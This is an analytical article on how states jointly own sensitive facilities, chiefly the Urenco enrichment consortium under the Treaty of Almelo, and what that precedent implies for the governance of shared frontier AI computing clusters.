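# Multinational ownership of sensitive facilities as a precedent for jointly owned AI clusters

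## What does it mean for several states to own one sensitive facility?

States sometimes own a costly or dangerous facility together. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands share Urenco, a company that enriches uranium for nuclear reactors, and France and four partners founded a second enrichment company, Eurodif. European governments run CERN, a particle physics laboratory on the French-Swiss border. Intelsat began as an intergovernmental satellite network, and the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada operate the International Space Station. A facility or company that states own or govern jointly in this way is a consortium. Each state with a share or a vote in it is a member, and the state where the facility stands is the host state.

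In 2004 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, appointed a group of experts to study shared nuclear plants. Their report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), traces Urenco to a commercial problem. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands could each have enriched uranium for their own power stations, but not at a competitive cost, so in the early 1970s they shared the expense through Urenco. An enrichment plant can also make material for bombs, and putting one in Germany was politically delicate at the time. The first German-owned capacity was therefore built in the Netherlands and run by an international team.

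Moving the plant to another host did not remove the difficulty, because any host country's police and army answer to one government. The group listed "breakout" among the risks, meaning that the host expels the foreign staff, leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty (under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons) and runs the plant without international control. An American plan of 1946 had already proposed international ownership to curb the spread of nuclear weapons. Proposals for shared AI projects also address the risk of a host seizing the facility. For example, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would give every founding government access to kill switches in case the United States took over the data centres.

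### Uranium enrichment

Natural uranium is a mixture of two main isotopes, forms of the same element that differ slightly in mass but are almost identical in chemistry. More than 99% is uranium-238, and 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium with 20% or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU). Nearly all commercial reactors use fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, according to the US Office of Nuclear Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). Weapon designers prefer more than 90%.

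Most modern plants do this with centrifuges. Operators feed a uranium gas into a tall cylinder whose rotor spins at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. The richer gas passes to the next machine, and the poorer gas returns to the previous one. Because each centrifuge achieves so little, a plant links hundreds or thousands of them in a chain called a cascade.

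Engineers measure the effort of sorting in separative work units (SWU). The number of units a job takes depends only on the concentrations of uranium-235 in the starting material (the feed), the product and the waste, whatever machine does the sorting. All the uranium-235 that goes in must come out in either the product or the waste, so if its shares in the feed, product and waste are *f*, *p* and *w*, each kilogram of product takes (*p* − *w*)/(*f* − *w*) kilograms of feed. For 5% fuel made from natural uranium, with 0.3% left in the waste, that is 0.047/0.004, or 11.75 kilograms.

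The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), worked out three such cases, each for one kilogram of product:

| Starting material | Product | Feed needed | Separative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5% reactor fuel | 11.75 kg | 7.29 SWU |
| Natural uranium | 93% weapons material | 232 kg | 202 SWU |
| 5% reactor fuel | 93% weapons material | 19.7 kg | 58 SWU |

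The last row shows why governments worry about fuel plants. Someone who starts from reactor fuel has already done 71% of the work of making weapons material. The share is this high because most of the unwanted uranium-238 is removed in reaching 5%, as 232 kilograms of natural uranium are reduced to 19.7 kilograms. The IAEA group put the share at nine-tenths for uranium enriched to 20%, the level some research reactors use.

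The centrifuges that supply one large power reactor could instead enrich enough uranium for roughly 15 simple gun-type bombs a year, or about 30 more efficient implosion bombs, even starting from natural uranium. Such a reactor needs about 20,000 kilograms of 5% fuel a year, which takes about 2,900 modern centrifuges to enrich. By Holdren's figures, a gun-type bomb takes 50 kilograms of 93% uranium and an implosion bomb about half that.

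The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for fuel or for weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Gas Centrifuge Technology* explains that the two kinds of cascade differ in how operators connect the machines. The IAEA group estimated that an enrichment plant's operators, if nobody restrained them, could make enough highly enriched uranium (HEU) for one bomb in as little as a few months. Inspectors who visit at short notice and sample the pipes have a good chance of noticing, but they have no power to stop it. The group also observed that the centrifuges needed to make one bomb's worth of HEU would fit in a good-sized conference room. A member that learns to build centrifuges may therefore not need the shared plant.

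### Frontier AI clusters

A frontier AI cluster is a computing site large enough to train or run the most capable AI models. It consists of buildings full of specialised chips, with the power supply, cooling and cabling to make them work together.

Training is the process that creates a model. Chips process enormous quantities of text, images and other data, and each time the model makes a mistake, software adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strengths of the connections inside it. The main stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Running the model, or inference, means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. Both are done at large scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates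 that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing capacity for research and training and the other half to run models for its users.

Like an enrichment cascade, an AI cluster has peaceful and dangerous uses. A model that finds flaws in software can help defenders or attackers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists help with biological and chemical weapons among the risks. Unlike enriched uranium, a model's weights can be copied. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, and a developer that has released its weights cannot recall them.

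Epoch AI, a research group that studies satellite images and building permits, ranks SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest AI data centre. Its computing hardware draws 1,246 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Its capacity equals that of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick. The site's figures are outside estimates, and *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives a power figure an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI also estimates that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace held, the largest private cluster would grow about tenfold while governments spent two years negotiating a shared one.

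Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The five largest sites all belong to American companies and are all in the United States, so a consortium that took over existing sites of that size would have the United States as its host. Even among private companies, ownership is a poor guide to who controls a site, because the owner and the user are often different firms. Amazon owns the site at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic trains and runs models, and Oracle owns the one at Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses.

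### Five kinds of control

The gap can be even wider when the owners are states. A share in a consortium may carry any of five powers, or none, and members can divide each power differently.

Voting rights are the most visible part of joint ownership. Urenco, for example, sells enrichment to other countries only if its three member states all agree. But votes depend on states keeping their promise to respect the result, and the state that hosts the facility can break that promise.

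Custody means physical possession of the facility, regardless of who owns shares in it. Five countries held shares in Eurodif, but its only plant was in France and under French management.

Know-how is the ability to build, repair and improve the equipment. The IAEA group sorted a member's access to technology into four levels: full access, knowledge of assembly and maintenance, knowledge of operation only, and no access. In later projects, Urenco has been able to build a plant in another country without giving that country access to the sensitive technology, an arrangement known as black-box transfer.

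AI developers have to guard their know-how as well as their model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, while the techniques behind them are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a member's engineers could take home much of a shared cluster's value without copying any weights.

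Outsiders who supply a facility's inputs have leverage over whoever has custody of it. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr and takes it back after use. Holdren estimates that before the American strikes of 2025, Iran's own centrifuges could not have enriched enough uranium for the reactor. The strength of this leverage depends on the input. A reactor needs new fuel regularly, whereas a chip keeps working after its supplier and owner fall out. Control of the electricity supply would give outsiders more leverage over a cluster, but the power will usually come from the host's own grid.

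The last power is the right to leave, and its most important detail is what a departing state may take with it. The treaty behind Urenco let any of its three members withdraw on one year's notice once ten years had passed.

### Two tests

Unilateral use is when one member uses the facility or its technology without the others' consent. It is a concern with members far from the site as much as with the host. A member might outvote the rest, learn the technology and build a plant at home, or withdraw with its share of the equipment.

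The second question is what a host would gain if it took physical control of the facility against the other members' will. That depends partly on whether it would then have a stock of finished material, working machines, people who can repair them, and a continuing supply of inputs. It also depends on what the host had before. The IAEA group tied the risk of breakout to placing a plant in a country that does not already have the technology. France had its own enrichment technology and nuclear weapons, so seizing Eurodif would have brought it little except its partners' money and fuel. The group credited Eurodif with restricting the risk of breakout, but much of that was due to the choice of host. The partners would have been far more exposed if they had held the same shares in a plant in a country without nuclear weapons.

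The group also argued that a multinational staff may deter a host from attempting breakout, because foreign colleagues would see the preparations. Foreign staff could plausibly give warning, but they would be less effective as an obstacle, because the group's own breakout scenario begins with the host sending them home.

For an AI cluster, the answer to the second question would depend on when the host seized the site. If finished weights were stored there in usable form, the host could run the model at once. If training were only half done, the host would have many chips and an incomplete model, and would need staff who knew how to finish training it.

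### Three legal forms

The simplest form of joint ownership is a company founded under national law, and the IAEA group gives Eurodif as an example. Such a company is quick to set up, but the state that passed the law can change or repeal it unless a treaty forbids that. The state can also enforce the law on partners abroad only if their governments consent or the partners have assets it can reach. Contracts among the shareholders do not solve these problems, because they bind only the firms that sign them.

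Urenco is a company supervised under a treaty. Its managers run the business, while a committee of the three governments decides political matters such as security classification, technology transfers to outsiders and the location of major plants. A government that changed its mind would have to break or leave an agreement with two others, a more serious step than amending its own statute.

CERN is an international organisation with its own legal personality, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Such an organisation usually signs a host agreement, a treaty with the state where it sits. These treaties commonly grant inviolability, which legally bars the host's authorities from entering or seizing the premises without consent. The IAEA group told founders of shared nuclear plants to settle early whether they wanted a separate legal entity and which immunities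 it should have in the host state and elsewhere. It also listed a stronger option, "extra-territorial" status, which would limit the host's jurisdiction over the site. Either way, the site's guards may be unable to resist the host's army, and the other members would have to decide how to respond to a breach by the host. The group wanted procedures ready for that at four levels: the partners, the IAEA, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the UN Security Council.

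## How do three governments control Urenco?

### Why three countries pooled their centrifuges

In the 1960s, power companies in Western Europe bought almost all their enriched uranium from the United States, which attached conditions to the supply. According to a history of Urenco by Dirk Bannink of Laka, a Dutch anti-nuclear documentation centre, the Americans would not let customers reprocess the spent fuel. Britain, West Germany and France wanted to reprocess it, officially to recover plutonium for a new type of reactor. European governments also expected to build many more nuclear power stations, which would need fuel.

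By 1968 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each developed centrifuges, but none had a commercial centrifuge plant. Dutch researchers, who had worked on the machines since 1954, started up a test installation of 70 that year. They had planned twice as many but were short of money. A few weeks later, probably on 17 December, all 70 imploded at once. The three governments had just drawn up a declaration of principles on working together, and the Dutch kept the accident secret from the other two during the negotiations.

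Britain had enriched uranium at Capenhurst since 1953, using an older method called gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium gas through porous barriers. By 1968 its engineers had concluded that centrifuges were cheaper, and stopped developing diffusion. West Germany's centrifuge research went back to the Second World War. Around 1960, American experts judged its programme the most extensive in the world, according to records published by the National Security Archive. They worried that an unfriendly country such as China might one day buy centrifuges on the open market. In 1961 the German and Dutch governments made their centrifuge work secret.

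A German enrichment plant was itself a concern. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, but by early 1969 it had still not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That April, a British member of parliament asked whether the joint project depended on West Germany signing the treaty. According to Hansard (1969), the record of parliamentary debates, the minister replied that signing was a matter for the Germans.

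Britain also had a diplomatic motive. It wanted to join the Common Market, the forerunner of the European Union, and France had the leading role there. *Spinning into Europe* (2002), a study of official documents, argues that the British government limited the partnership to two countries to weaken France's position and its ties with West Germany. The government pursued a European source of enriched uranium even though this risked serious friction with the United States.

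### What needs all three votes

The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it came into force on 19 July 1971. The UK government presented the text to Parliament as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). Under Article I, each government may take part in the joint companies on equal terms with the other two, or name a firm to do so in its place. A government therefore cannot demand a larger share on the grounds that it buys more fuel or contributed a better centrifuge.

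Article II sets up a Joint Committee with one representative from each government. Each has one vote, the chair changes every year, and every decision must be unanimous. Under paragraph 5, all three must agree before:

- anyone transfers information from the collaboration outside the three countries, or licenses its use there;
- anyone exports equipment or materials from the collaboration outside the three countries;
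- the joint companies choose the site of a major plant;
- the ownership or founding documents of the joint companies change.

The committee also settles questions about secrecy rules and inspections, and it approves research that the three governments fund jointly. Under paragraph 7 it can issue directives on all these matters, and the companies must carry them out.

Approvals and directives both require unanimity, so any one government can stop the technology from spreading, but none can tighten the rules alone. If the Netherlands objects to the export of centrifuges to another country, the export cannot go ahead. But if the Netherlands wants a new directive to stop something that Urenco is already free to do, Britain or Germany can block the directive, and Urenco can continue.

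The same rule makes the partnership hard to enlarge or reform. Italy and Belgium had formally expressed interest in joining by March 1970, according to Hansard (1970), but the treaty's entry in the Dutch government's register still lists only the three founders. An amendment needs the committee's approval and then written acceptance from every government. The three had never amended the treaty by 2020, and Dutch ministers saw no need to because they thought the text was flexible enough for changing political conditions.

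Outsiders cannot tell how often a government has used its veto. In 2020 members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked whether the Netherlands had declined to veto exports of depleted uranium (the waste from enrichment) to Russia. Ministers replied that the committee's discussions and votes are confidential (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2020). The secrecy protects centrifuge designs and commercial information, but it also prevents a parliament from checking how its own government voted.

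### Limits on independent plants and research

Article III bars the three governments from commercial centrifuge enrichment outside the partnership and from helping anyone else do it. Otherwise, each member could build a rival plant at home, and a veto over Urenco would have little effect.

In return, Urenco must try to meet every order from customers in the three countries, even if it has to build more capacity. If Urenco and the other governments will not provide all the extra money, the customer's own government, or firms in its territory, can offer to pay the rest, and Urenco must then fill the order. This weakens one of the best arguments for a national plant, that partners might one day refuse to supply fuel.

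The rule on research is looser. A government that wants to start a new centrifuge programme for commercial purposes must first offer it to the joint company. If the company has not accepted within four months, the government may do the research itself. Before using the results, it must offer them to the company on fair terms and wait another four months. The other governments get early warning of the plan and two chances to take part, but they cannot stop a government that is willing to wait.

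Eight months was a short time in centrifuge development, but the capacity of the largest AI cluster would more than double in that time at the pace Epoch AI has estimated.

Article III restricts only commercial work, and other articles deal with weapons and inspections. Britain has asked Urenco to help it make reactor fuel for defence purposes, according to a letter from the Dutch foreign minister to parliament (Berendsen 2026, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*).

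### Disputes and withdrawal

Article VIII sets out three steps for settling disputes about the treaty. The Joint Committee first looks for a friendly settlement. If the committee fails, the governments try to settle the matter directly. After that, any government involved can ask for arbitration. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a chair. If one side refuses to appoint an arbitrator, the other can ask the president of the European Court of Human Rights to make the appointment. The three arbitrators decide by majority, and there is no appeal.

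However, any other member can prevent arbitration by objecting "on security grounds", and the treaty has no procedure for testing whether the objection is genuine. Arbitration could therefore settle a dispute over royalties or costs, but a government accused of misusing centrifuge technology could probably keep the case from the arbitrators.

Article XV required a member to wait ten years and give a year's notice before leaving, so the earliest a member could leave was July 1982. When a member withdraws, the members must negotiate the consequences, including who keeps the plants, machines and patents, which the treaty does not settle in advance. A departing host state would have an advantage in those negotiations because it would have a working plant on its own territory.

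When a member leaves, Article XVII requires the members to agree on how to continue the protection of secret information, the undertakings on weapons and the inspections. Until they do, the existing rules on all three remain in force, so a departing government cannot escape them by refusing to negotiate. Article III is not among these rules, so a former member could build its own commercial plant if it respected the secrecy rules and agreed with its former partners on the use of the shared technology.

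No government has withdrawn, but the possibility that one might has affected decisions. Bannink reports that officials expected one member's departure to end the whole treaty, and with it the common controls on centrifuge technology. Governments therefore threatened to leave to force a decision, for example in a dispute over Brazil. A right of exit can weaken a veto, because a member that blocks its partners too often risks losing the treaty that gives it the veto.

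### The company under the treaty

In December 1969 the British government told Parliament that one joint company, with headquarters in Britain, would own and run the enrichment plants, and another, with headquarters in Germany, would design and build them (Hansard, 1969). For the first two decades the partners shared less than this plan suggested. Each plant remained more or less national, while Urenco sold the plants' output and a German-based company called Centec coordinated research. In 1993 the partners merged their enrichment businesses and made Urenco the owner of all the plants.

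Urenco is an English company. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of it, and the German energy companies E.ON and RWE each own a sixth. The German state has never owned shares, but it has a veto in the Joint Committee. E.ON and RWE have a say in the business but no seat on the committee.

Urenco runs plants at Capenhurst in Britain, Almelo in the Netherlands, Gronau in Germany and Eunice in New Mexico. S&P's *Tear Sheet* (2026), a credit rating report, puts their combined capacity in 2025 at 17.2 million separative work units a year, enough for more than 100 large reactors. Orano, the French company the report uses for comparison, had about 7.5 million. Almelo had a capacity of about 5.1 million units in January 2025 and Eunice about 4.9 million in 2023, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026). Urenco announced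 in its *Half Year 2026 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026) another plant at Eunice that would raise the site's output by nearly half.

Spreading the plants reduces what a host would gain commercially by seizing one. The Dutch government could take over Almelo, but it would have less than a third of Urenco's capacity, and its partners could keep supplying customers from the other sites. The spread does much less to limit the military danger, because a weapons programme would need only a small fraction of the centrifuges at Almelo.

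Three bodies divide the decisions:

| Body | Who votes | Rule | Examples of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee | One representative of each government | Unanimity | Technology transfers, exports, sites of major plants, changes of ownership |
| Board | Two directors named by each third of the shares, an independent chair and two executives | Majority | Strategy, budget, large projects, choice of executives |
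| Shareholders | The British and Dutch holding companies and the one that E.ON and RWE share | Unanimity for changes to the company's structure | Articles of association |

No shareholder has a veto on the board. If all nine directors vote, the four named by any two shareholders need only one more vote for a majority, even if the third shareholder's directors object. Urenco's *Governance* page explains that English law requires each director to promote the success of the company for its shareholders as a whole, so directors are not simply delegates of the shareholders that named them.

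Governments keep ownership of Urenco separate from their work on the Joint Committee. In the Netherlands, the finance ministry manages the shares and discusses the agenda with the Dutch holding company before every board meeting. The economics ministry sits on the Joint Committee, with help from the foreign ministry, and the finance ministry takes no part in that work. The committee usually meets twice a year and never holds joint meetings with the shareholders.

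The committee meets only twice a year, so it sets limits and leaves managers to run the business. Managers choose customers, negotiate prices and sign contracts, which the Dutch finance minister does not see. They can make even politically contentious deals, provided that these stay within the committee's limits and the company obtains its export licences. For example, Urenco's Dutch subsidiary stopped sending depleted uranium to Russia in 2009 for commercial reasons, but Urenco later signed a new enrichment contract with Tradewill, a subsidiary of a Russian state-owned firm. Members of the Tweede Kamer objected in 2020, citing the sanctions on Russia and its conduct after the downing of flight MH17. The ministers replied that contracts were the company's responsibility and that the deliveries broke no sanctions.

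### The attempted sale

In 2013 all of Urenco's owners wanted to sell or were prepared to, for reasons described in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013). E.ON and RWE had hoped to sell for more than a decade, and Germany's 2011 decision to give up nuclear power convinced them to do so. The British government wanted the money to reduce the national debt. By some estimates the whole company was worth about $15 billion.

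The Netherlands had preferred to keep its shares, but a British sale would have left it as a minority owner among private investors, and it thought buying more shares would be too expensive. In May 2013 the Dutch government therefore announced that it would sell too, provided other safeguards protected nuclear safety, fuel supplies and control of the technology (*Government wishes to sell shares in URENCO*, 2013). It told parliament that a joint sale would also bring a better price, because buyers usually pay more for a controlling stake.

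Experts disagreed about whether it mattered for security who owned the shares. Hibbs and Rengifo thought a sale was unlikely to spread the technology because the governments, not the shareholders, were responsible for protecting it. They pointed out that the private German owners had never challenged the governments' authority. But two governments had owned most of the company during that time, so the German example does not show how Urenco would behave if private investors owned all of it.

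The Dutch government relied on this public majority. Its ministers said in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2017) that the British and Dutch shares, two-thirds of the total, ensured that Urenco carried out the Joint Committee's decisions and prevented the shareholders' meeting from acting against the public interest. The treaty already obliged Urenco to obey the committee, so the Dutch evidently doubted that this would be enough under different owners.

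To replace the majority, the Dutch wanted the three governments to have the power to approve shareholders, suspend their voting rights and dismiss directors who put security at risk. Other owners and possible buyers warned that such powers would make the shares unattractive. In 2013 the parties agreed that nobody would sell until new safeguards were in place. In February 2016 the Dutch government told parliament that the eventual plan combined a Dutch law with a new company structure. The structure would include a special share giving the British and German authorities powers of their own.

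The three governments reached agreement in the summer of 2016. Germany insisted on a structure that ruled out a stock market listing, because it was unsure whether German law would let it screen and remove the shareholders of a listed company. Britain and the Netherlands would have accepted a listing under certain conditions. E.ON and RWE wanted to keep the option of a listing for commercial reasons, and on 13 October they rejected the plan in writing. The law would work only if Urenco changed its articles of association, which required the consent of E.ON and RWE under the shareholders' agreement. The minister gave up on presenting the bill, as he explained in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2016).

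Two companies with a third of the shares had blocked a plan that all three governments supported. Their veto came from a contract among shareholders, not from the treaty, which the plan would have left unchanged. They could not have blocked the plan if the treaty had allowed the governments to change Urenco's articles of association themselves. A consortium that admits private owners therefore needs to decide in advance whether those owners can block new security rules.

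The episode also shows that leaving the company is harder than leaving the treaty. A government can withdraw from the treaty on a year's notice, whatever its partners think. An owner needs the approval of all three governments in the Joint Committee to sell its shares, and the 2013 agreement added a further condition. In January 2018 the Japanese press reported that a Japanese state bank and the American company Centrus planned to bid for at least half of Urenco. Urenco denied that it was in talks with the Japanese government, according to Nuclear Engineering International. By 2020 the Dutch government had ruled out a sale for the time being, and in June 2026 the same owners still held the same thirds. The Dutch finance minister has scheduled a new evaluation of the state's shareholding for 2026, according to the ministry's *Brief van de minister van Financiën* (2026).

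## Can a Urenco member use the technology alone?

On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to help rebuild a fuel cycle for defence reactors. These reactors power British submarines, which run on weapons-grade uranium. *Deutscher Urananreicherer* (Wyputta, 2026) reports that Urenco said the request concerned its site at Capenhurst. Urenco has until now enriched uranium for civil power stations, so the request tests whether one member can use the shared centrifuges for its own purposes.

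Britain probably can use the technology alone. The treaty behind Urenco restricts commercial competition and the spread of nuclear weapons to new states, and a British military plant would involve neither.

### Britain's need for submarine fuel

Britain made military HEU at Capenhurst from 1955 to 1962. Since then its only source has been the United States, under a 1958 defence agreement last amended in 2024. The agreement allows American transfers of HEU for naval fuel. Britain seems to be worried about whether the United States will have enough to spare, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program*. The United States stopped making HEU in 1992 and no longer has a plant that can produce it. Its navy has been using up material that the government declared surplus. The American government has now ordered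 a pilot enrichment plant from BWXT, which suggests that it does not want to depend on that stock alone.

Britain will need nuclear fuel for its submarines for decades. The UK Government's *A National Endeavour* guarantees the building of four Dreadnought submarines and lists a new nuclear fuels programme among its defence projects.

Submarines can run on uranium below weapons grade. French naval reactors use low-enriched uranium, and experts believe Russian ones use highly enriched uranium that is still below weapons grade. British reactors need weapons-grade uranium, so a plant that fuels them could also supply uranium for bombs.

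Such a plant could be small. By Holdren's figures, producing a tonne of uranium enriched to 93% takes about 202,000 separative work units, just over 1% of Urenco's annual capacity.

In November 2024, the government first announced that it was exploring a new fuel cycle. In the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024), it promised to respect the Non-Proliferation Treaty, keep civil and defence materials apart, and maintain Britain's 1995 moratorium on making material for nuclear weapons. The moratorium does not cover submarine fuel, but the International Panel on Fissile Materials points out that Britain would need a way to prove that none of the new uranium went into weapons if it wanted others to believe in the moratorium.

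### The treaty's limits on military use

In the text of the Treaty of Almelo that the UK government published, Article VI, paragraph 1 obliges the members to ensure that nobody uses the shared information, equipment or material to help a non-nuclear-weapon state acquire nuclear weapons. It defines such a state as one that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, so the rule forbids using the shared technology to help Germany or the Netherlands acquire nuclear weapons, but doesn't forbid using it for British ones.

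Under paragraph 2, the joint companies may not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs or "other nuclear explosive devices", wherever their plants are. A submarine reactor is not an explosive device, so even Urenco's own plant at Capenhurst could enrich uranium for submarines without breaking this promise.

Article VII requires inspections to check that members comply with Article VI. The inspections must be consistent with each member's international obligations, and Britain has lighter obligations than its partners. As a nuclear-weapon state, Britain opens civil sites to the IAEA under a voluntary agreement. The International Panel on Fissile Materials concludes that Article VII would stop Britain from removing the Capenhurst plant from the list of sites open to inspection. But if the plant made military material, Britain could legally withdraw that material from the IAEA's oversight.

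The panel thinks the partners would be unlikely to approve military production inside a Urenco plant, because they founded the company to develop commercial uses of the centrifuge. The treaty's wording only partly supports this argument. Article I refers to exploiting the process on a commercial basis, but the preamble describes the aim as supplying enriched uranium "for purposes other than the manufacture of nuclear weapons", a category that includes submarine fuel.

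Britain could avoid this argument by building a separate plant outside Urenco, which the panel considers the most practical course. Article III of the Treaty of Almelo bars members from commercial centrifuge enrichment outside the partnership, but a plant that made fuel only for the Royal Navy would not be commercial, because it would sell nothing. The ban in Article VI(2) and the inspections in Article VII would not apply either, because the plant would not belong to a joint company. The treaty would even allow such a plant to make uranium for warheads, and only Britain's moratorium would prevent it.

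Article IV is a more serious obstacle, and the panel's analysis omits it. Under its second paragraph, a member may use information it receives under the treaty only for the collaboration's purposes, "except as may otherwise be agreed". The rule applies to commercial and military use alike. If a British military plant relied on German or Dutch know-how that the British government had received through the partnership, Britain would appear to need its partners' agreement.

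Britain would also need the right to use the designs. Annex I gives the joint company all patents and know-how from the members' joint research. The company must license them free of charge for work within the collaboration, and on commercial terms for purposes other than centrifuge enrichment. A separate British enrichment plant fits neither description, so the annex would not require Urenco to license the technology to it. The treaty left Britain the rights to its own earlier centrifuges, but those designs are more than 50 years old.

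### Who could refuse the centrifuges

Each government has a veto in the Joint Committee, but the committee may not have the power to stop Britain. It decides on transfers of information and exports of equipment "outside the territories of the Contracting Parties", and Capenhurst is inside them. It also approves the sites of major plants, but only those that belong to the collaboration. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the committee has no explicit power to deny centrifuges to a member or attach conditions to their supply.

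A partner could argue that the committee has an implied power to forbid the plant, but the committee could forbid it only if Britain's representative voted to do so. Britain could also block arbitration by objecting on security grounds.

The partners can also block the supply of centrifuges. Urenco buys its centrifuges from the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which it owns in equal parts with the French company Orano under a second treaty, signed in Cardiff in 2005. The panel argues that the Netherlands, Germany and France could each instruct their representatives in these companies to vote against selling machines to a British military plant.

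France has the strongest position, because Orano holds half of ETC. Urenco holds the other half, but the Netherlands owns only a third of Urenco, and no shareholder has a veto on its board. The German government has no shares, so it would have to persuade E.ON and RWE. The Dutch and German governments might therefore find it harder to block a sale than the panel suggests, unless they acted together or with France.

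Britain and its partners could each cite the Treaty of Cardiff, which the UK government published as *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007). The treaty entitles Urenco and Orano to as many centrifuges as they certify that they need for their own enrichment. The British government could not claim that entitlement for a plant it owned. But the four governments also promised to ensure that ETC does not discriminate between customers or plants on their territories, and the clause makes no distinction between civil and military customers. Britain could cite it against a refusal to supply centrifuges. The partners could reply with Article IX, which repeats the Almelo rule that a government may use shared information only for the collaboration unless the others agree.

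If the partners settled the matter by a vote in ETC, the public might never learn how they decided. The panel notes that such a vote would technically be internal company business, and it is unclear how far parliaments could examine it.

### The Dutch, German and French responses

The Dutch government has shown no wish to block the plan. On the day of Urenco's announcement, Foreign Minister Berendsen wrote to parliament that when Urenco was founded, Britain had reserved the right to use the company's technology for national defence. Berendsen added that Urenco was obliged to cooperate and that its involvement was compatible with international law. The cabinet also believed the plan contributed to the collective security of the Netherlands and its allies. According to the panel, the government did not indicate that it would ask parliament for approval, and an accompanying memo ruled out giving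 further details in public.

The letter does not name the clause that obliges Urenco to cooperate. The closest provision in the published treaty is the duty in Article III to fill enrichment orders from customers in the three countries when their government provides the money. That article does not exclude military customers, but it concerns enrichment that Urenco does itself, so it is hard to read as a duty to help a member build a separate plant.

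Whether Britain needs new consent therefore depends largely on the reservation that the Dutch minister described, and the panel says it is unclear whether anyone documented it at the time. If all three governments accepted a written reservation, it could count as the agreement that Article IV requires, and Britain would need no new consent. If the understanding was only informal, Germany could argue that Britain still has to ask. The Dutch letter makes that less of a problem for Britain, since one of its two original partners has in effect agreed.

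Germany had issued no public statement when the panel published its analysis. The panel suggested that the government might still have been working out its position, might have wanted to avoid a public debate, or might have felt less pressure to comment because the German shares belong to E.ON and RWE.

The German government's plan to buy those shares for about four billion euros emerged from a budget session of the Bundestag on 12 November, according to *Militärische Interessen* (2026), on the anti-nuclear campaign site umweltFAIRaendern. The reasons are apparently geostrategic, according to *Bericht* (2026), on the news site FinanzNachrichten. *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026), in the newspaper taz, goes further and suggests that the government wants the stake partly for military purposes.

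Mona Neubaur, the Green economics minister of North Rhine-Westphalia and head of the state's nuclear regulator, told Wyputta (2026), in *Atomare Rüstung*, that the reports left her stunned. She objected to federal support for turning Urenco from energy towards military use. *Kiesewetter begrüßt geplanten Urenco-Einstieg des Bundes* (FinanzNachrichten, 2026) reports that the Christian Democrat defence politician Roderich Kiesewetter welcomed the plan.

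If the purchase goes through, Germany will be able to choose two of Urenco's directors itself. It could use them to resist the British project or to support it, and the price alone is not enough to tell which. But all three governments in the Joint Committee must consent to the sale. Britain could therefore block a purchase that Germany wants, which makes Germany less likely to refuse openly over submarine fuel.

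An earlier case also suggests that Germany would not object. The American government considered using Urenco's uranium to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that makes nuclear warheads more powerful. Hubertus Zdebel, a German Left politician, cited American government reports that the Joint Committee had no objections. umweltFAIRaendern's *US nuclear weapons* quotes Zdebel as urging Germany to use its veto to prevent uranium deliveries for this purpose. This is weak evidence of how Germany voted, because Zdebel opposed the deliveries and the committee's proceedings are secret.

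France is even less likely to object. Its only enrichment plant, Georges Besse II, uses ETC's centrifuges and supplies LEU for French naval reactors. If France argued that the centrifuges were for civil use only, the argument would also apply to its own use of them.

The panel expects the project to go ahead. If it does, the British plant will not be a clear case of unilateral use, because at least one partner has accepted it. The episode also does not show whether Britain could get modern centrifuges if the Netherlands, Germany and France all opposed the sale.

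### Unequal terms from the start

The three governments have equal votes and the right to equal shares, but they accepted different restrictions. Britain already had nuclear weapons in 1970, and its partners did not ask it to give up military enrichment as a condition of joint ownership. Even if Britain withdrew, it would lose little freedom, because the weapons rules that would still apply to it do not restrict its own arsenal.

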